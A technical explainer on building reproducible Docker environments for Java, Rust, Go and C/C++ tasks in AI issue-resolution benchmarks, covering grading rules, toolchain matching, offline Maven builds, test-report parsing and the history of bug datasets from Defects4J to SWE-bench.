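# Building reproducible test environments for Java, Rust, Go and C/C++ repositories in issue-resolution benchmarks

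## How an issue becomes a graded task, and what compilation adds

An issue-resolution benchmark measures how well an AI system repairs real software. Each task gives the system a repository, which holds a project's source code and history, and an issue from that project. An issue is a report, filed on a site such as GitHub, that describes a bug or requests a feature. The system edits the code and submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. A program called the harness then runs the project's tests on the edited code and uses only the results to determine whether the patch resolved the issue. A system's resolution rate is the share of issues it resolves.

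*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) established this format with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Most Python projects are fairly easy to test this way because an interpreter runs the source files directly, so the next test run uses any changed lines. Java, Rust, Go, C and C++ projects must be built first. A toolchain (the compiler, the build tool and the standard libraries, each at some version) has to turn the source into something runnable before any test can start, and again after every patch. The build can fail because the patch is bad, but also because a library is no longer available online or the compiler is too new for the project, and test results alone don't show which of these happened.

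### From pull request to task

Each task starts as a pull request, a change that a developer proposes to a project and that the maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, if its text or commit messages linked it to an issue (as in "fixes #24"), and if it edited at least one file with a testing-related word in its path. The benchmark needs those edited tests because it later uses them to grade solutions.

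The builders then take four things from each pull request. The system receives two of them: the base commit, which is the state of the repository just before the developers' fix, and the issue text, including any comments older than the pull request's first commit. The builders leave out later comments because they could give the solution away. The other two, which the system does not receive, are the test patch and the fix patch, often called the gold patch. The test patch contains the developers' changes to files with a testing-related word in the path, and the fix patch contains the rest of their changes.

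Splitting a change into fix and test patches by file path is crude, and this shows more in compiled projects than in Python ones. In a C++ project, the build tool may not compile a new test until a line is added to a build file. If that file is outside the test directory, the split puts the line in the fix patch, and a system that hasn't seen the line is unlikely to add it.

The builders then validate each candidate task. They install the project at the base commit, apply the test patch, run the affected test files and save the output. Then they apply the fix patch and run the same tests again. A log parser converts the raw output of both runs into a status for each named test. Jimenez and colleagues wrote a separate parser for each repository because test output differs between projects. A test that fails before the fix patch and passes after it is called a fail-to-pass test, and it checks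 whether the issue is resolved. A test that passes both times is called a pass-to-pass test, and it checks for regressions. The builders discard any candidate that has no fail-to-pass test or hits an error during this process. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

To evaluate a system, the harness goes through the same steps with the system's patch in place of the fix patch. Let F be the task's fail-to-pass tests, P its pass-to-pass tests and s(t) the status of test t in the new log. The grading rule is then:

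resolved if and only if s(t) = pass for every t in F ∪ P

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as an empty patch. Tests that failed even with the developers' fix do not count. Jimenez and colleagues add two rules that matter a great deal when code must be compiled. A listed test that is missing from the log counts as failed, and a patch scores zero if it does not apply or if the test command does not run.

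### Docker images and three senses of reproducibility

A test run depends on operating-system packages, a toolchain and libraries as well as the project's source code. Benchmark builders now usually package all of these in a Docker image, which is a stored file system. A container is an isolated process that starts from an image and shares the host machine's kernel. Docker builds an image from a Dockerfile, a text file whose instructions name a starting image, install packages and copy files.

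An image is a stack of read-only layers, each a set of file additions, changes and deletions, which Docker combines into a single view. As Docker's *Understanding the image layers* explains, different images can share their lower layers, so a hundred tasks from one Rust project need only one copy of the Rust compiler. Each container also gets its own writable directory on top. Whatever a test run creates or deletes stays in that directory, and the next container starts from the same unchanged image. If the builders compile the base commit while making the image, the compiled files stay in a layer, and a build tool that tracks changes can often rebuild only what a patch affects.

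Calling such an environment "reproducible" can mean that someone can rebuild the image from its Dockerfile later, run a stored image again, or get the same results from repeated test runs.

Rebuilding is the hardest to guarantee. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes a bit-for-bit identical result, a functionally equivalent one (the same components at the same versions) and a build that still finishes but may meet neither standard. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile and obtained a working image from 56.1% of them. When Solarin built each of those images twice, 2.7% were bit-for-bit identical, and standardizing the timestamps made another 18.6% identical.

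The 2.7% figure reflects a stricter standard than a benchmark needs. When Solarin rebuilt the official image for the Go language, two of its five layers differed from the published ones, but only in timestamps and metadata; the layer with the Go toolchain matched exactly. Such differences would hardly affect test results. However, he ran both builds on a single platform, which mostly leaves out the gradual changes in installed software that matter to a benchmark. A Dockerfile that requests a package without a version installs whatever is current that day, so an image built next year may contain a different compiler. The remedy is dependency pinning, which fixes the exact version of everything the build downloads, often in a lockfile that the build tool reads.

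Rerunning a stored image avoids most of this, since the downloads and installations have already happened. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* recommends this approach to most users, who don't need to build images themselves. Malka and colleagues note the drawbacks that someone has to archive large binary files and that an image usually fits only one hardware architecture. For SWE-bench's harness, for example, x86_64 processors are recommended and ARM support is experimental.

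Neither property makes the tests repeatable. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code in the same image, depending on thread scheduling, the clock or the network. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, a benchmark that covers Java, Go, Rust, C, C++, JavaScript and TypeScript, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw unstable results from Java and C tests. They attributed these to excessive thread concurrency and reduced the parallelism. Even rare flakiness matters because a patch must pass every listed test. Their average task from cli/cli, GitHub's command-line tool, lists about 2,000 tests. If each of these failed at random once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, a correct patch would pass all of them only about 82% of the time.

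### One missing name

Interpreted and compiled projects differ most when a new test uses a function that the developers' fix adds. This is common because developers write the test and the fix together.

In Python, the damage can be confined to one test or one file. If the unknown name is inside a test function, Python looks it up only when that line executes, so that test fails and the others still run. If the test file imports the name at the top, the whole file fails to load, but the other test files are unaffected. By default, pytest, a widely used Python test runner, doesn't run the remaining tests after such a loading error, so the harness has to turn on the option to continue or run the files one at a time. Jimenez and colleagues removed every task whose test log before the fix contained an import error or an attribute error, reasoning that a system could hardly guess the names the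 developers chose.

A compiler has to resolve every name before it can produce a program, so one undefined symbol in a test file prevents every test in the same test program from running, including old tests unrelated to the issue. The number of tests affected depends on how the project divides them among programs. According to its help text, Go's test command recompiles each package (roughly, a directory of source files) with its test files and runs a separate test program for each package, so an undefined name in one package's tests doesn't affect the other packages' tests. In a C++ project that links all its tests into one executable, an undefined name in any test file prevents all the tests from running.

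The counts that Zan and colleagues published show the scale. They recorded each test's status with the test patch applied and the fix patch still missing, for tests that pass once the fix is in:

| Repository | Language | Pass | Fail | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cli/cli | Go | 1,997.0 | 2.9 | 31.0 |
| clap-rs/clap | Rust | 489.5 | 3.1 | 378.8 |
| tokio-rs/tokio | Rust | 26.6 | 0.0 | 287.4 |
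| fmtlib/fmt | C++ | 9.3 | 0.0 | 9.3 |

*Average number of tests per task.*

A test's result can be missing because of a compile error, but also because the run stopped early or printed the test's name differently. On average, tasks from tokio, a Rust library for asynchronous programs, have almost no tests that run and fail before the fix. They rely instead on none-to-pass tests, which give no result before the fix patch and pass after it. Benchmarks have had to adopt special rules for counting these tests.

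### One bug, from report to verdict

A hypothetical Go library handles durations such as "1h30m". Its `parse` package turns text into minutes and has 14 tests. Its `format` package, which uses `parse`, turns minutes back into text and has 9 tests. A user reports that "1h30", with no unit after the 30, comes back as one hour, and asks for an error named `ErrMissingUnit` instead. The maintainers merge a pull request that defines this error, returns it when a unit is missing, and adds a test named `TestMissingUnit` to the `parse` test file.

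The build can fail before any test runs. The benchmark's builders have to choose a Go toolchain that accepts code of this age, download the external modules the library uses, and compile the unmodified base commit. The build fails if the toolchain is too old or if an author has deleted a required module. When builds failed, Zan and colleagues read the error logs and corrected the Dockerfile if they could; otherwise, they discarded the pull request.

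Suppose that the image works. Three test runs then give this picture:

| Tests | Base commit | With test patch | With test patch and fix patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TestMissingUnit` | does not exist yet | no result | pass |
| 14 older tests in `parse` | pass | no result | pass |
| 9 tests in `format` | pass | pass | pass |

In the middle column, compilation fails because `ErrMissingUnit` is undefined, so none of the 15 tests in `parse` runs. This failure is expected. The run on the bare base commit, which Zan and colleagues include and the original SWE-bench procedure does not, helps to distinguish it from a failure caused by a broken environment. The 14 older tests passed in that run, so the toolchain and modules were working.

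The build can break again when the harness applies the fix patch, if the developers' fix needs a module that the project did not use before and the image holds only the base commit's modules. Even when the run succeeds, Go's default output has one line per package and does not name the tests that passed, so the harness has to request verbose output for the parser to identify them.

An AI system receives the base commit and the issue text, and submits a patch. If the patch defines `ErrMissingUnit` and returns it correctly, the code compiles, every listed test passes and the issue counts as resolved. If the patch behaves correctly but names the error `ErrNoUnit`, the test file does not compile, `TestMissingUnit` is missing from the log, and the test counts as failed under the rule. That result is defensible here because the user had asked for the name `ErrMissingUnit`. If the issue text had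 not mentioned it, the task would have been close to impossible.

A third patch might fix the logic but leave an unused import, which Go's compiler treats as an error. `parse` would then fail to compile, as would `format`, which depends on it, so the log would list no tests. A Python project with the same unused import would have run and passed its tests.

In C and C++, Zan and colleagues found that compiled files from an AI system's own trial builds could stop the harness from applying the system's patch. Where the build and the tests are separate commands, a harness that skips the build tests the old code. Kabir Khandpur, who introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine languages, accordingly lists building the codebase as a separate step in his validation procedure. SWE-bench's harness also sets a time limit for each task, and a rebuild that exceeds the limit leaves no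 results to parse.

All of these produce the same "unresolved" result. Running the developers' own fix can at least show whether a task is passable, and SWE-bench's harness accepts that patch as a submission under the name "gold". If the gold patch fails too, the fault lies with the environment or the tests, and the task can't be used to evaluate the system.

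## From bug datasets to SWE-bench's Docker harness, 2014 to mid-2024

Researchers ran into these environment problems nearly ten years before SWE-bench. To evaluate tools that locate or repair bugs, they needed real bugs, each with a faulty version, a fixed version and a test that distinguishes them. Both versions had to build years after developers wrote them, when the compilers and libraries they needed had often changed or disappeared.

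### Handwritten build files and virtual machines

*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) collected 357 bugs from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, the database points to revisions in the program's own version history and adds a patch and a list of bug-exposing tests. It does not store a build environment, so the user has to supply the toolchain. At first this meant Java 7, the version on which Just and colleagues had reproduced every bug.

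Most of the manual effort went into making old revisions build with the same commands. Over ten years, the Apache Commons libraries moved from Ant, a Java build tool, to Maven, which also downloads a project's dependencies, and then back to Ant. For each program, Just and colleagues wrote build files that translate standard commands such as "compile" and "test" into whatever a given revision uses. They considered this a one-time effort because the build configurations of their chosen programs changed at most four times in 12 years.

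Most revisions also came with tests that already failed. A script removes every test that fails on the fixed version and checks that at least one of the remaining tests fails on the faulty one. Just and colleagues reviewed each fix by hand, removed unrelated changes, and created the faulty version by undoing only the remaining changes. If the developers added an unrelated function in the same commit, both versions contain it, so a test that calls it compiles with both. A SWE-bench base commit, by contrast, lacks everything the pull request added. Just and colleagues did not report how many candidate bugs they failed to reproduce.

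Defects4J has since grown, and version 3.0.1 has 854 active bugs from 17 projects. Its maintainers have raised the required Java version from 7 to 8 and then to 11, and they list ten more bugs as deprecated because newer Java versions behave differently. The framework also runs every test in the Los Angeles time zone because some tests fail unexpectedly in other time zones. SWE-bench-java reused some of the dataset's repositories in 2024.

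C programs depend more directly on the operating system, which usually supplies the compiler, the header files and many of the libraries. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, 2015) introduced a C counterpart. ManyBugs contains 185 defects from nine projects of up to 2.8 million lines of code. Its creators preserved the environment as a virtual machine image, which includes its own operating system and kernel. The dataset's website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, offers one image with Fedora 13, the Linux version used for the original results, and another with Fedora 20. Users of these images have to unpack the defects into a specific directory or reconfigure the programs, probably because a configured C build records absolute file paths.

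### Reusing the developers' build instructions

Handwritten build files limit a dataset to a few programs. But many projects already keep machine-readable build instructions for continuous integration, in which an outside service builds and tests every proposed change. *BugSwarm* (Tomassi, Dmeiri et al., 2019) used the records of one such service, Travis CI, which began running builds in Docker containers in late 2014.

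Their software looks for two consecutive builds with the same configuration, where the first failed and the second passed. It recovers both versions of the code, selects the Travis CI image that matches the date in the original log, generates the build script from the project's configuration file and runs both versions five times. A run counts as reproduced if its log matches the original in build status, the numbers of passed and failed tests, and the names of the failed tests.

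Tomassi and colleagues found about 448,000 such pairs in 670 Java and Python projects. They could still locate the code and a suitable image for 101,265 of them. They tried to reproduce 55,586 and succeeded with 3,091, or 5.56%. The whole effort took about 60,000 hours of computing time.

Compilation does not explain this low yield, since by the published counts 9.5% of the attempted Java pairs were reproducible, against 3.5% of the Python pairs. Counting only pairs with a failed test narrows the gap to 3.1% against 2.3%, because many of the Java pairs are builds that stopped with an error. Tomassi and colleagues inspected the logs of 100 pairs they could not reproduce, or 200 individual runs. A dependency failed to install in 59 runs, a link was dead or the network failed in another 57, and a further 38 failed because of problems with Travis CI's own commands.

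BugSwarm's pairs of failed and successful builds also differ from pairs of bug reports and fixes. When developers commit a fix together with its test, no build fails, so BugSwarm misses the bug. SWE-bench's procedure recovers such cases by applying the test patch to the base commit. Conversely, many BugSwarm pairs concern configuration rather than code. *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024) cites a review in which Durieux and Abreu judged 96.4% of the dataset unsuitable for research on fault localization and automatic repair. BugSwarm's developers replied in *A Note About* (2019) that they had never meant the dataset for a single application and that users should select pairs by their recorded characteristics.

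### How old builds stop working

In July 2022, Zhu and Rubio-González rebuilt every bug in five Java datasets for *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets* (2023). They checked whether the expected tests still failed on the faulty version and whether all tests passed on the fixed one.

| Dataset | Bugs | Measures to preserve the environment | Still reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | Handwritten build files, libraries on the dataset's own server | 96.9% |
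| BugSwarm (Java) | 1,795 | One Docker image per bug | 69.0% |
| Bears | 251 | None beyond the project's Maven build | 54.6% |
| GrowingBugs | 570 | Defects4J's framework, without updates to its library server | 29.8% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | None | 26.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BugSwarm, which also requires the overall build status to match. Without that requirement, its figure rises to 77.3%. Bears and Bugs.jar do not include the Java version each bug needs, so Zhu and Rubio-González used Java 8 for both. This made little difference, because the 242 bugs that called for older Java versions still failed to build with them. The study does not cover C, so it has no comparable figure for ManyBugs.

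BugSwarm's losses are the most instructive for later benchmarks because each bug had its own Docker image. The images preserved the Java version, but the build script inside still downloaded libraries on every run. Zhu and Rubio-González tested all 1,795 bugs about every 12 days for 13 months and found that 62.6% broke at least once. The breakages came in bursts, with 14 bugs breaking in a typical round and 379 in the worst.

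The most common cause, which affected 730 bugs, was that Maven used an old version of an encryption protocol that servers no longer accepted. In other cases, a package archive disappeared or a repository began refusing unencrypted connections. In one project, 91 bugs broke because the configuration allowed any version of a package above a minimum, and the newest version was incompatible.

Most of these failures can be fixed with little extra storage. Zhu and Rubio-González patched the builds until 1,700 bugs worked again, then saved the downloaded libraries inside the images, which grew by 5.1% on average. When they cut off the internet, only 54.1% of the 1,700 still ran, because some builds needed files that the Java build tools do not manage and some tests contacted websites. After further repairs, 1,257 bugs ran offline, and at least 95% of these stayed reproducible in each of 20 checks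 over the next eight months. That rate covers only about 70% of the bugs at the start of the study and leaves out the hardest cases to isolate.

GitBug-Java includes only bugs that can be run offline. Silva and colleagues searched GitHub for Java repositories with at least 20 stars and found 66,042. They could run the developers' own test workflows locally for 1,363 of them, about 2%. They examined 51,276 commits from these repositories' 2023 history and found 348 candidate fixes that changed source code.

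For each candidate, Silva and colleagues ran the tests on the fixed version and then saved the state of the Docker container, including every downloaded library. The saved states averaged 412.3 MiB. Running the fixed version first meant that the image also included any new library the fix required. The step failed for seven candidates because some tests exceeded the ten-minute limit and some dependencies had disappeared since the code was first run.

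They then ran each remaining candidate five times without internet access and kept it only if all five runs gave identical results. This eliminated 100 candidates that needed the network or had flaky tests, and Docker errors eliminated another 13. Manual review removed 29 of the remaining 228, mostly because the commits only reorganized code or added features. The final dataset has 199 bugs from 55 repositories, but 81 come from a single project, the vehicle-tracking server Traccar.

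### SWE-bench moves into containers

When Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023, its harness set up Python environments directly on the machine that ran the evaluation, without this kind of isolation. A Python environment is a directory that holds one version of the interpreter and one set of packages, so one machine can keep separate environments for old and new versions of Django, a web framework.

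Such a directory leaves the rest of the system to the host, and tests can rely on a lot of software there. For several versions of the plotting library matplotlib, SWE-bench's current installation recipe begins with the image tool ImageMagick, the video tool FFmpeg and parts of the LaTeX typesetting system, none of which Python's package installer, pip, provides. When tests ran directly on the host, a correct patch could pass or fail depending on what else the user had installed, and two groups could not be sure that a difference between their scores came from their AI systems.

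In 2024, researchers at Princeton and staff at OpenAI wrote Dockerfiles for the benchmark, and the harness began to run each task in a container. It builds the images in three stages, each on top of the one before. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs AI benchmarks, later published a detailed account of them, with a Django task as its example:

| Image | What it adds for the Django task | Which tasks can share it |
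|---|---|---|
| Base | Ubuntu 22.04, system packages and the package manager conda | All Python tasks |
| Environment | Python 3.6 and the packages that this version of Django requires | Django tasks with the same requirements |
| Instance | The Django repository at the base commit, installed from source | This task only |

The middle stage saves the most work. Installing an interpreter and a long list of packages takes time and depends on outside servers, but the result hardly changes between two Django issues a week apart. SWE-bench's 850 Django tasks, 37% of the total, need only 12 environment images, so the harness does this installation 12 times instead of 850. If a builder changes one task's instance stage, Docker reuses everything beneath it.

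By default, the harness keeps the base and environment images on disk and discards the instance images after use. The SWE-bench team estimated that this would take about 100 GB, compared with 2,000 GB if users also kept every instance image for faster evaluation.

### Epoch AI's registry of stored images

The original design still required each user to build the images. A developer working on one computer only has to do this once. But Epoch AI runs its evaluations on temporary cloud machines so that others can audit them, and every new machine would have to rebuild all the images.

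The results could also change from one build to the next, because SWE-bench's Dockerfiles generally do not pin versions. The Django example specifies "asgiref >= 3.3.2", and BugSwarm lost 91 bugs to this kind of open-ended requirement. If a package moves or disappears, the build fails outright, and some of SWE-bench's issues date from 2015. Epoch AI built 2,290 of the 2,294 images for x86_64 processors and put them in a public registry.

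Epoch AI reduced the size of the images to make the registry practical. It first corrected the estimate of their original total size from 3,129 GiB, which counted shared layers again for every image, to 684 GiB, which counts each shared layer once.

Most of the savings came from moving material out of the instance stage, where each task stores its own copy. In the Django example, the top layer took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's version history. Epoch AI moved the repository download to the environment stage, so the instance stage only has to switch to the right commit, and the layer shrank to 40 MB. For one matplotlib task, moving the system packages down a stage cut the top layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB. These and smaller changes brought the full registry down to 67 GiB. The images for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, went from 189 GiB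 to 30 GiB.

Old toolchains can complicate even routine maintenance. In one of the smaller changes, Epoch AI's engineer set a standard option to 1 to stop pip from storing its downloads in the images, and some old tasks no longer built. Although the base image contains a recent pip, conda installs a different one to match each task's Python version, and releases before pip 19 crash on that setting. Setting the option to 0 works for every task, although current documentation recommends the opposite.

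With the stored images, Epoch AI could run SWE-bench Verified on many models in 62 to 73 minutes each, using one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. That is about eight seconds per task, including the time the model takes to write its patch. The developers of the AI coding system OpenHands had reported more than ten minutes per task on one machine and about 20 seconds with 32 machines in parallel. The images explain only part of the difference, because Epoch AI also relied on high limits for requests to the models and notes that the OpenHands machines were probably less powerful.

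Epoch AI warned that an AI system might find the developers' fix in the stored version history, through a version tag or a leftover commit from after the base commit. It kept the history anyway so that its images would match those the original scripts would produce.

### Where compiled projects do not fit

In the Django image, pip installs the project in "editable" mode, so the installed package points to the source directory and a patch takes effect without a new installation. Compiled projects need a rebuild after each patch. Stored compiled files can speed up the rebuild, but they belong to one base commit, so they have to go into the instance image, where they enlarge the layer that Epoch AI worked to shrink. In SWE-bench's own tasks for old versions of matplotlib, which includes C++ code, the recipe runs a build command and then a normal installation, so a later change may reach the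 tests only if the harness repeats both.

SWE-bench's layers also rest on the assumption that dependencies can be installed before the project's code is added. The Java build tools Maven and Gradle, and Rust's standard build tool, Cargo, normally download missing libraries during the build. If the environment image has a compiler but not these libraries, each evaluation may need network access, as BugSwarm's did. To avoid this, the benchmark's builders must run the project's build while making the image or download its libraries in some other way.

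Finally, conda can install nearly every Python version that SWE-bench needs, and pip can install most of the packages. No single pair of tools does this for compiled languages. One Java project may need Java 8 with Maven and another Java 17 with Gradle, while a C++ project may take its compiler, build tool and libraries from the operating system. When extending SWE-bench to other languages, Kabir kept a base image for each language but specified the installation and test commands by hand for every task. Setup work on a repository can also be shared by fewer tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which has about seven tasks per repository, than in SWE-bench, which has an average of 191.

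## The first Java port, August 2024

In August 2024, Zan, Huang and colleagues, whose group later built Multi-SWE-bench, released SWE-bench-java, a set of 91 Java issues with SWE-bench's format and grading rule. They adapted SWE-bench's Docker harness but had to find a working build for each issue by hand.

They first identified the build tool from the files in the repository. A `pom.xml` file indicates Maven, and `build.gradle` indicates Gradle. Travis CI, a continuous-integration service, also checks for Maven and Gradle files and runs Ant if it finds none, according to its *Build a Java project*. Next, they read the required version of the Java Development Kit (JDK) from the build configuration. The JDK contains the Java compiler, the standard library and the Java virtual machine (JVM), which executes compiled Java code. Finally, they tried commands until the project compiled.

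### From 70 repositories to 91 issues

The group collected 70 candidate repositories from popular GitHub projects and Defects4J, and manually selected 19. They then crawled these projects' pull requests and kept those that had a linked issue and changed test files.

| Stage | Issues left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Linked issue and changed test files | 1,979 | |
| Code compiles | 308 | 16% |
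| At least one fail-to-pass test and no regression | 137 | 44% |
| Manual review | 91 | 66% |

The benchmark kept 4.6% of the crawled issues, and compilation failures eliminated most of the others. If every issue had compiled and the later stages had kept the same proportion of issues as they did, the benchmark would have had about 585 issues.

The 91 remaining issues come from only six repositories. The setup instructions for Multi-SWE-bench's Java harness list them. Three are parts of Jackson, a library that converts between Java objects and formats such as JSON. The others are Gson, Google's library for the same purpose; Dubbo, a framework for communication between services; and Jib, which builds Docker images for Java programs. One part of Jackson, jackson-databind, supplies 49 of the 91 issues. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from Amazon, reports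 that 85% of the issues are related to Jackson.

This concentration is a likely result of building environments by hand. Once a recipe works for one jackson-databind issue, it probably needs few changes for the next issue from the same year, whereas a new repository needs a new recipe. The concentration also means that a resolution rate on SWE-bench-java depends mostly on how well a system handles one family of libraries.

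### Matching the JDK to the build

The version number in a build configuration is often not enough to determine which JDK to install. In a `pom.xml`, it usually gives the language level, which sets the Java syntax the compiler accepts and the oldest JVM that can run the compiled code. A newer JDK can often compile for an older level, so a project at level 8 might build with JDK 8, 11 or 17.

It might also build only with JDK 8. Java's developers removed JAXB, a widely used XML library, from JDK 11, so code that relied on the built-in copy no longer compiles there. JDK 17 blocks most access to the JDK's own private fields by default, so some older tests that depend on that access, directly or through a testing library, compile and then crash. The compiler in JDK 20 rejects level 7. A builder can therefore read a plausible version from the configuration but has to run the tests to confirm it.

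Gradle adds another constraint because it runs on a JVM itself, and each release supports a limited range of Java versions. Gradle's compatibility table includes these limits:

| Java version | Gradle releases that can run on it |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 to 8.14 |
| 11 | 5.0 to 8.14 |
| 17 | 7.3 and later |
| 21 | 8.5 and later |

A repository that used Gradle 4.10 at its base commit cannot build on JDK 11, even if its own code would compile there. The builder has to use an older JDK or upgrade Gradle, and upgrading Gradle can break build scripts written for the old release.

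Newer projects can avoid this conflict with toolchains, a Gradle feature that lets the build tool run on one JVM and compile and test the project with another. According to the *release notes* for Gradle 8.5, the previous release could compile and test with Java 21 but could not run on it. An image for such a project needs two JDKs. If the second is missing, Gradle may try to download it during the build, depending on its configuration, which fails in a container without internet access. One remedy is to install every JDK that might be needed. Pigweed's *kotlin build env.dockerfile*, for building the Kotlin language, installs JDK 8, 11, 17, 21 and 25, each at an exact version.

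The build tool needs a fixed version too. Many repositories contain a wrapper script, named `mvnw` for Maven or `gradlew` for Gradle. An accompanying properties file specifies the exact release, which the script downloads the first time it runs. Microsoft's Aspire toolkit uses the wrapper in the images it generates so that the build uses the tool version the repository specifies, according to a comment in *JavaDockerfileGenerator.cs*. If a project has no wrapper, whoever builds the environment has to choose a release. One Apache project's Dockerfile installs Maven 3.9.9 from the foundation's archive, which keeps old releases.

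### A Dockerfile for offline tests

The following Dockerfile prepares a hypothetical Maven project with several modules, including `parser`. The directory `base` holds the repository at the base commit, and `fixed` holds the same code with the test patch and fix patch applied.

```dockerfile
# Stage 1: run both versions once to collect their downloads
FROM eclipse-temurin:8u322-b06-jdk-focal AS downloads
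COPY base/  /base/
COPY fixed/ /fixed/
RUN cd /base  && ./mvnw -B clean test -Dmaven.test.failure.ignore=true
RUN cd /fixed && ./mvnw -B clean test -Dmaven.test.failure.ignore=true

# Stage 2: the image in which the harness tests patches
FROM eclipse-temurin:8u322-b06-jdk-focal
COPY --from=downloads /root/.m2/ /root/.m2/
COPY base/ /repo/
WORKDIR /repo

# -o works offline; -pl and -am select a module and those it needs
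CMD ./mvnw -B -o clean test -pl parser -am -Dmaven.test.failure.ignore=true
```

The `FROM` lines specify an exact build of JDK 8 on Ubuntu 20.04, whereas the tag `8-jdk` would move to a newer build with each update. One of the test services for Apache SkyWalking, a monitoring tool, uses the same Java build.

Maven saves its downloads in `.m2`, in the user's home directory. These include the project's libraries, the plugins that perform the build steps, and the copy of Maven that the wrapper fetches. Copying `.m2` into the final image therefore provides all of them. Gradle has a similar directory, `.gradle`, and can work without a network using the `--offline` option.

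As in GitBug-Java, the first stage also runs the fixed version, so that the saved downloads include any library the developers' fix adds. Docker discards the first stage, so the image that an AI system might see contains neither the fix nor its compiled files. The saved downloads can still reveal which new library the developers chose.

Docker's guide for Java applications uses Maven's `dependency:go-offline` command, which downloads dependencies without building the project. This approach is less suitable here because the command can miss files that plugins download only when they run. For example, Surefire, the plugin that runs the tests, fetches an adapter for the project's test framework once it has determined which one the project uses. The guide also puts `.m2` in a cache mount, a directory that Docker keeps on the build machine to speed up the next build but doesn't include in the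 image. A benchmark that copied this recipe would therefore have to download the libraries again at every evaluation.

The setting `maven.test.failure.ignore` makes Maven continue when a test fails, which is useful because old projects often have failing tests. Compile errors and failed downloads still stop the image build. Adding `|| true` to the command would hide those errors too, and the builder might discover a missing library only when the gold patch fails.

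Even so, the first stage works only if the libraries are still online when the builder runs it. Two kinds of dependency often cause trouble.

A Maven version that ends in `-SNAPSHOT` refers to unreleased code. Its developers can upload new builds under the same name, and the servers that host snapshots usually delete old ones. Jackson's developers work on its parts in parallel, so a development version of jackson-databind typically requires a snapshot of jackson-core, which may be gone two years later. The builder can then use the final release with the same number, though it may contain changes made after the base commit, or compile jackson-core from a commit with a matching date. Once a copy is in the image, running Maven offline keeps it from looking for a newer one.

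The other kind is a library whose host has closed. Many Gradle builds from the 2010s download from JCenter, a server that JFrog closed to new packages in 2021. In August 2024, JFrog began redirecting JCenter's traffic to Maven Central, the main public server for Java libraries, so a library that existed only on JCenter can no longer be downloaded from it. The builder can point the build to another server, but editing `build.gradle` alters the base commit, and a patch to the same lines may then fail to apply. A settings file in `.m2` or a Gradle initialization script can redirect the downloads without changing the repository.

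### Modules and test reports

Large Java projects consist of modules, each with its own source code, tests and build file. Running every module's tests for every patch can take a long time, so the last line of the Dockerfile tests only `parser`. The option `-am` ("also make") includes the modules that `parser` depends on.

Without `-am`, Maven looks for those modules in `.m2`. If the builder once ran `mvn install`, which saves a project's own modules there, Maven uses the old copies. The tests in `parser` would then run against the unfixed code even if a system had fixed a bug in a neighboring module, and the failed test would be the only error in the log. The Dockerfile above avoids this by running `test`, which does not save the modules.

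When a single test class is selected with `-am`, Maven searches for it in every included module, and Surefire can stop the build at the first module that does not contain it. Another option prevents this, but its name differs between Surefire versions. Some repositories also contain projects outside the main list of modules. For example, SkyWalking's developers build a nested test service by running the main directory's wrapper with `-f`, which selects the service's own `pom.xml`.

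The harness then needs the result of each test. By default, Maven's console output has one line per test class, with the number of tests run, failed and skipped. It names failed tests but not those that passed. A log parser that reads only the console can record that `ParserTest` passed, but not which test methods the class contains.

Surefire also writes an XML file for each test class to `target/surefire-reports` in each module, and Gradle writes similar files to `build/test-results`. The files contain an entry for every test method, with a nested element if the method failed, crashed or was skipped. They avoid the interleaved console lines that parallel test runs can produce.

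Method names let a task separate new tests from old ones in the same class. EvalScope's *swe bench multilingual agentic* reproduces a SWE-bench Multilingual task from Druid, a database, whose fix adds a power function to the existing arithmetic operations. The fail-to-pass test is `ArithmeticPostAggregatorTest#testPow`, and `testDiv` and `testQuotient` in the same class are pass-to-pass tests. If the harness recorded only classes, the whole class would count as one fail-to-pass test. A correct patch would still pass, unless an unrelated method in the class failed even with the developers' fix. In that case the class would never pass, and the builders would have to drop the task.

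If a patch does not compile, no tests run and Surefire writes no new XML reports, but reports from an earlier run may still be in the directory. A parser that reads them would mark broken code as passing. The `clean` step in the Dockerfile deletes old reports first.

### Patches on top of compiled code

The `clean` step also deletes compiled files, so storing them in the image no longer saves time. Deleting them is still worthwhile because incremental compilation can break, as it did when Zan, Huang and colleagues applied a patch over code they had already compiled.

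An incremental build recompiles only the files that seem to have changed, which in Java can produce an inconsistent program. Suppose class `A` defines a constant `LIMIT = 10` and class `B` uses it. The compiler copies the value 10 into the compiled file for `B`. If a patch changes the constant to 20 and the build recompiles only `A`, `B` still uses 10. Similarly, if a patch changes a method's signature, `B` may still refer to the old method, and the program crashes when `B` tries to call that method. If a patch deletes a source file, its compiled class can remain, and tests may keep using it.

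Modern versions of Gradle track these relationships between classes. Recent versions of Maven's compiler plugin usually recompile a whole module when they detect a change, but an old base commit often specifies an old plugin. Starting from a clean directory is slower, but the result does not depend on the state of the image.

Incorrect base commits caused further problems. Some of these errors may have occurred because the target branch can gain new commits between the base GitHub records for a pull request and the merge, and because projects such as Jackson maintain several release branches at once. With the wrong base, the fix patch may not apply, or the code may already contain part of the fix, so that the supposed fail-to-pass test passes from the start. The build file can also request libraries from a different stage of the project. Rashid and colleagues later defined the base as the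 commit onto which the maintainers merged the pull request.

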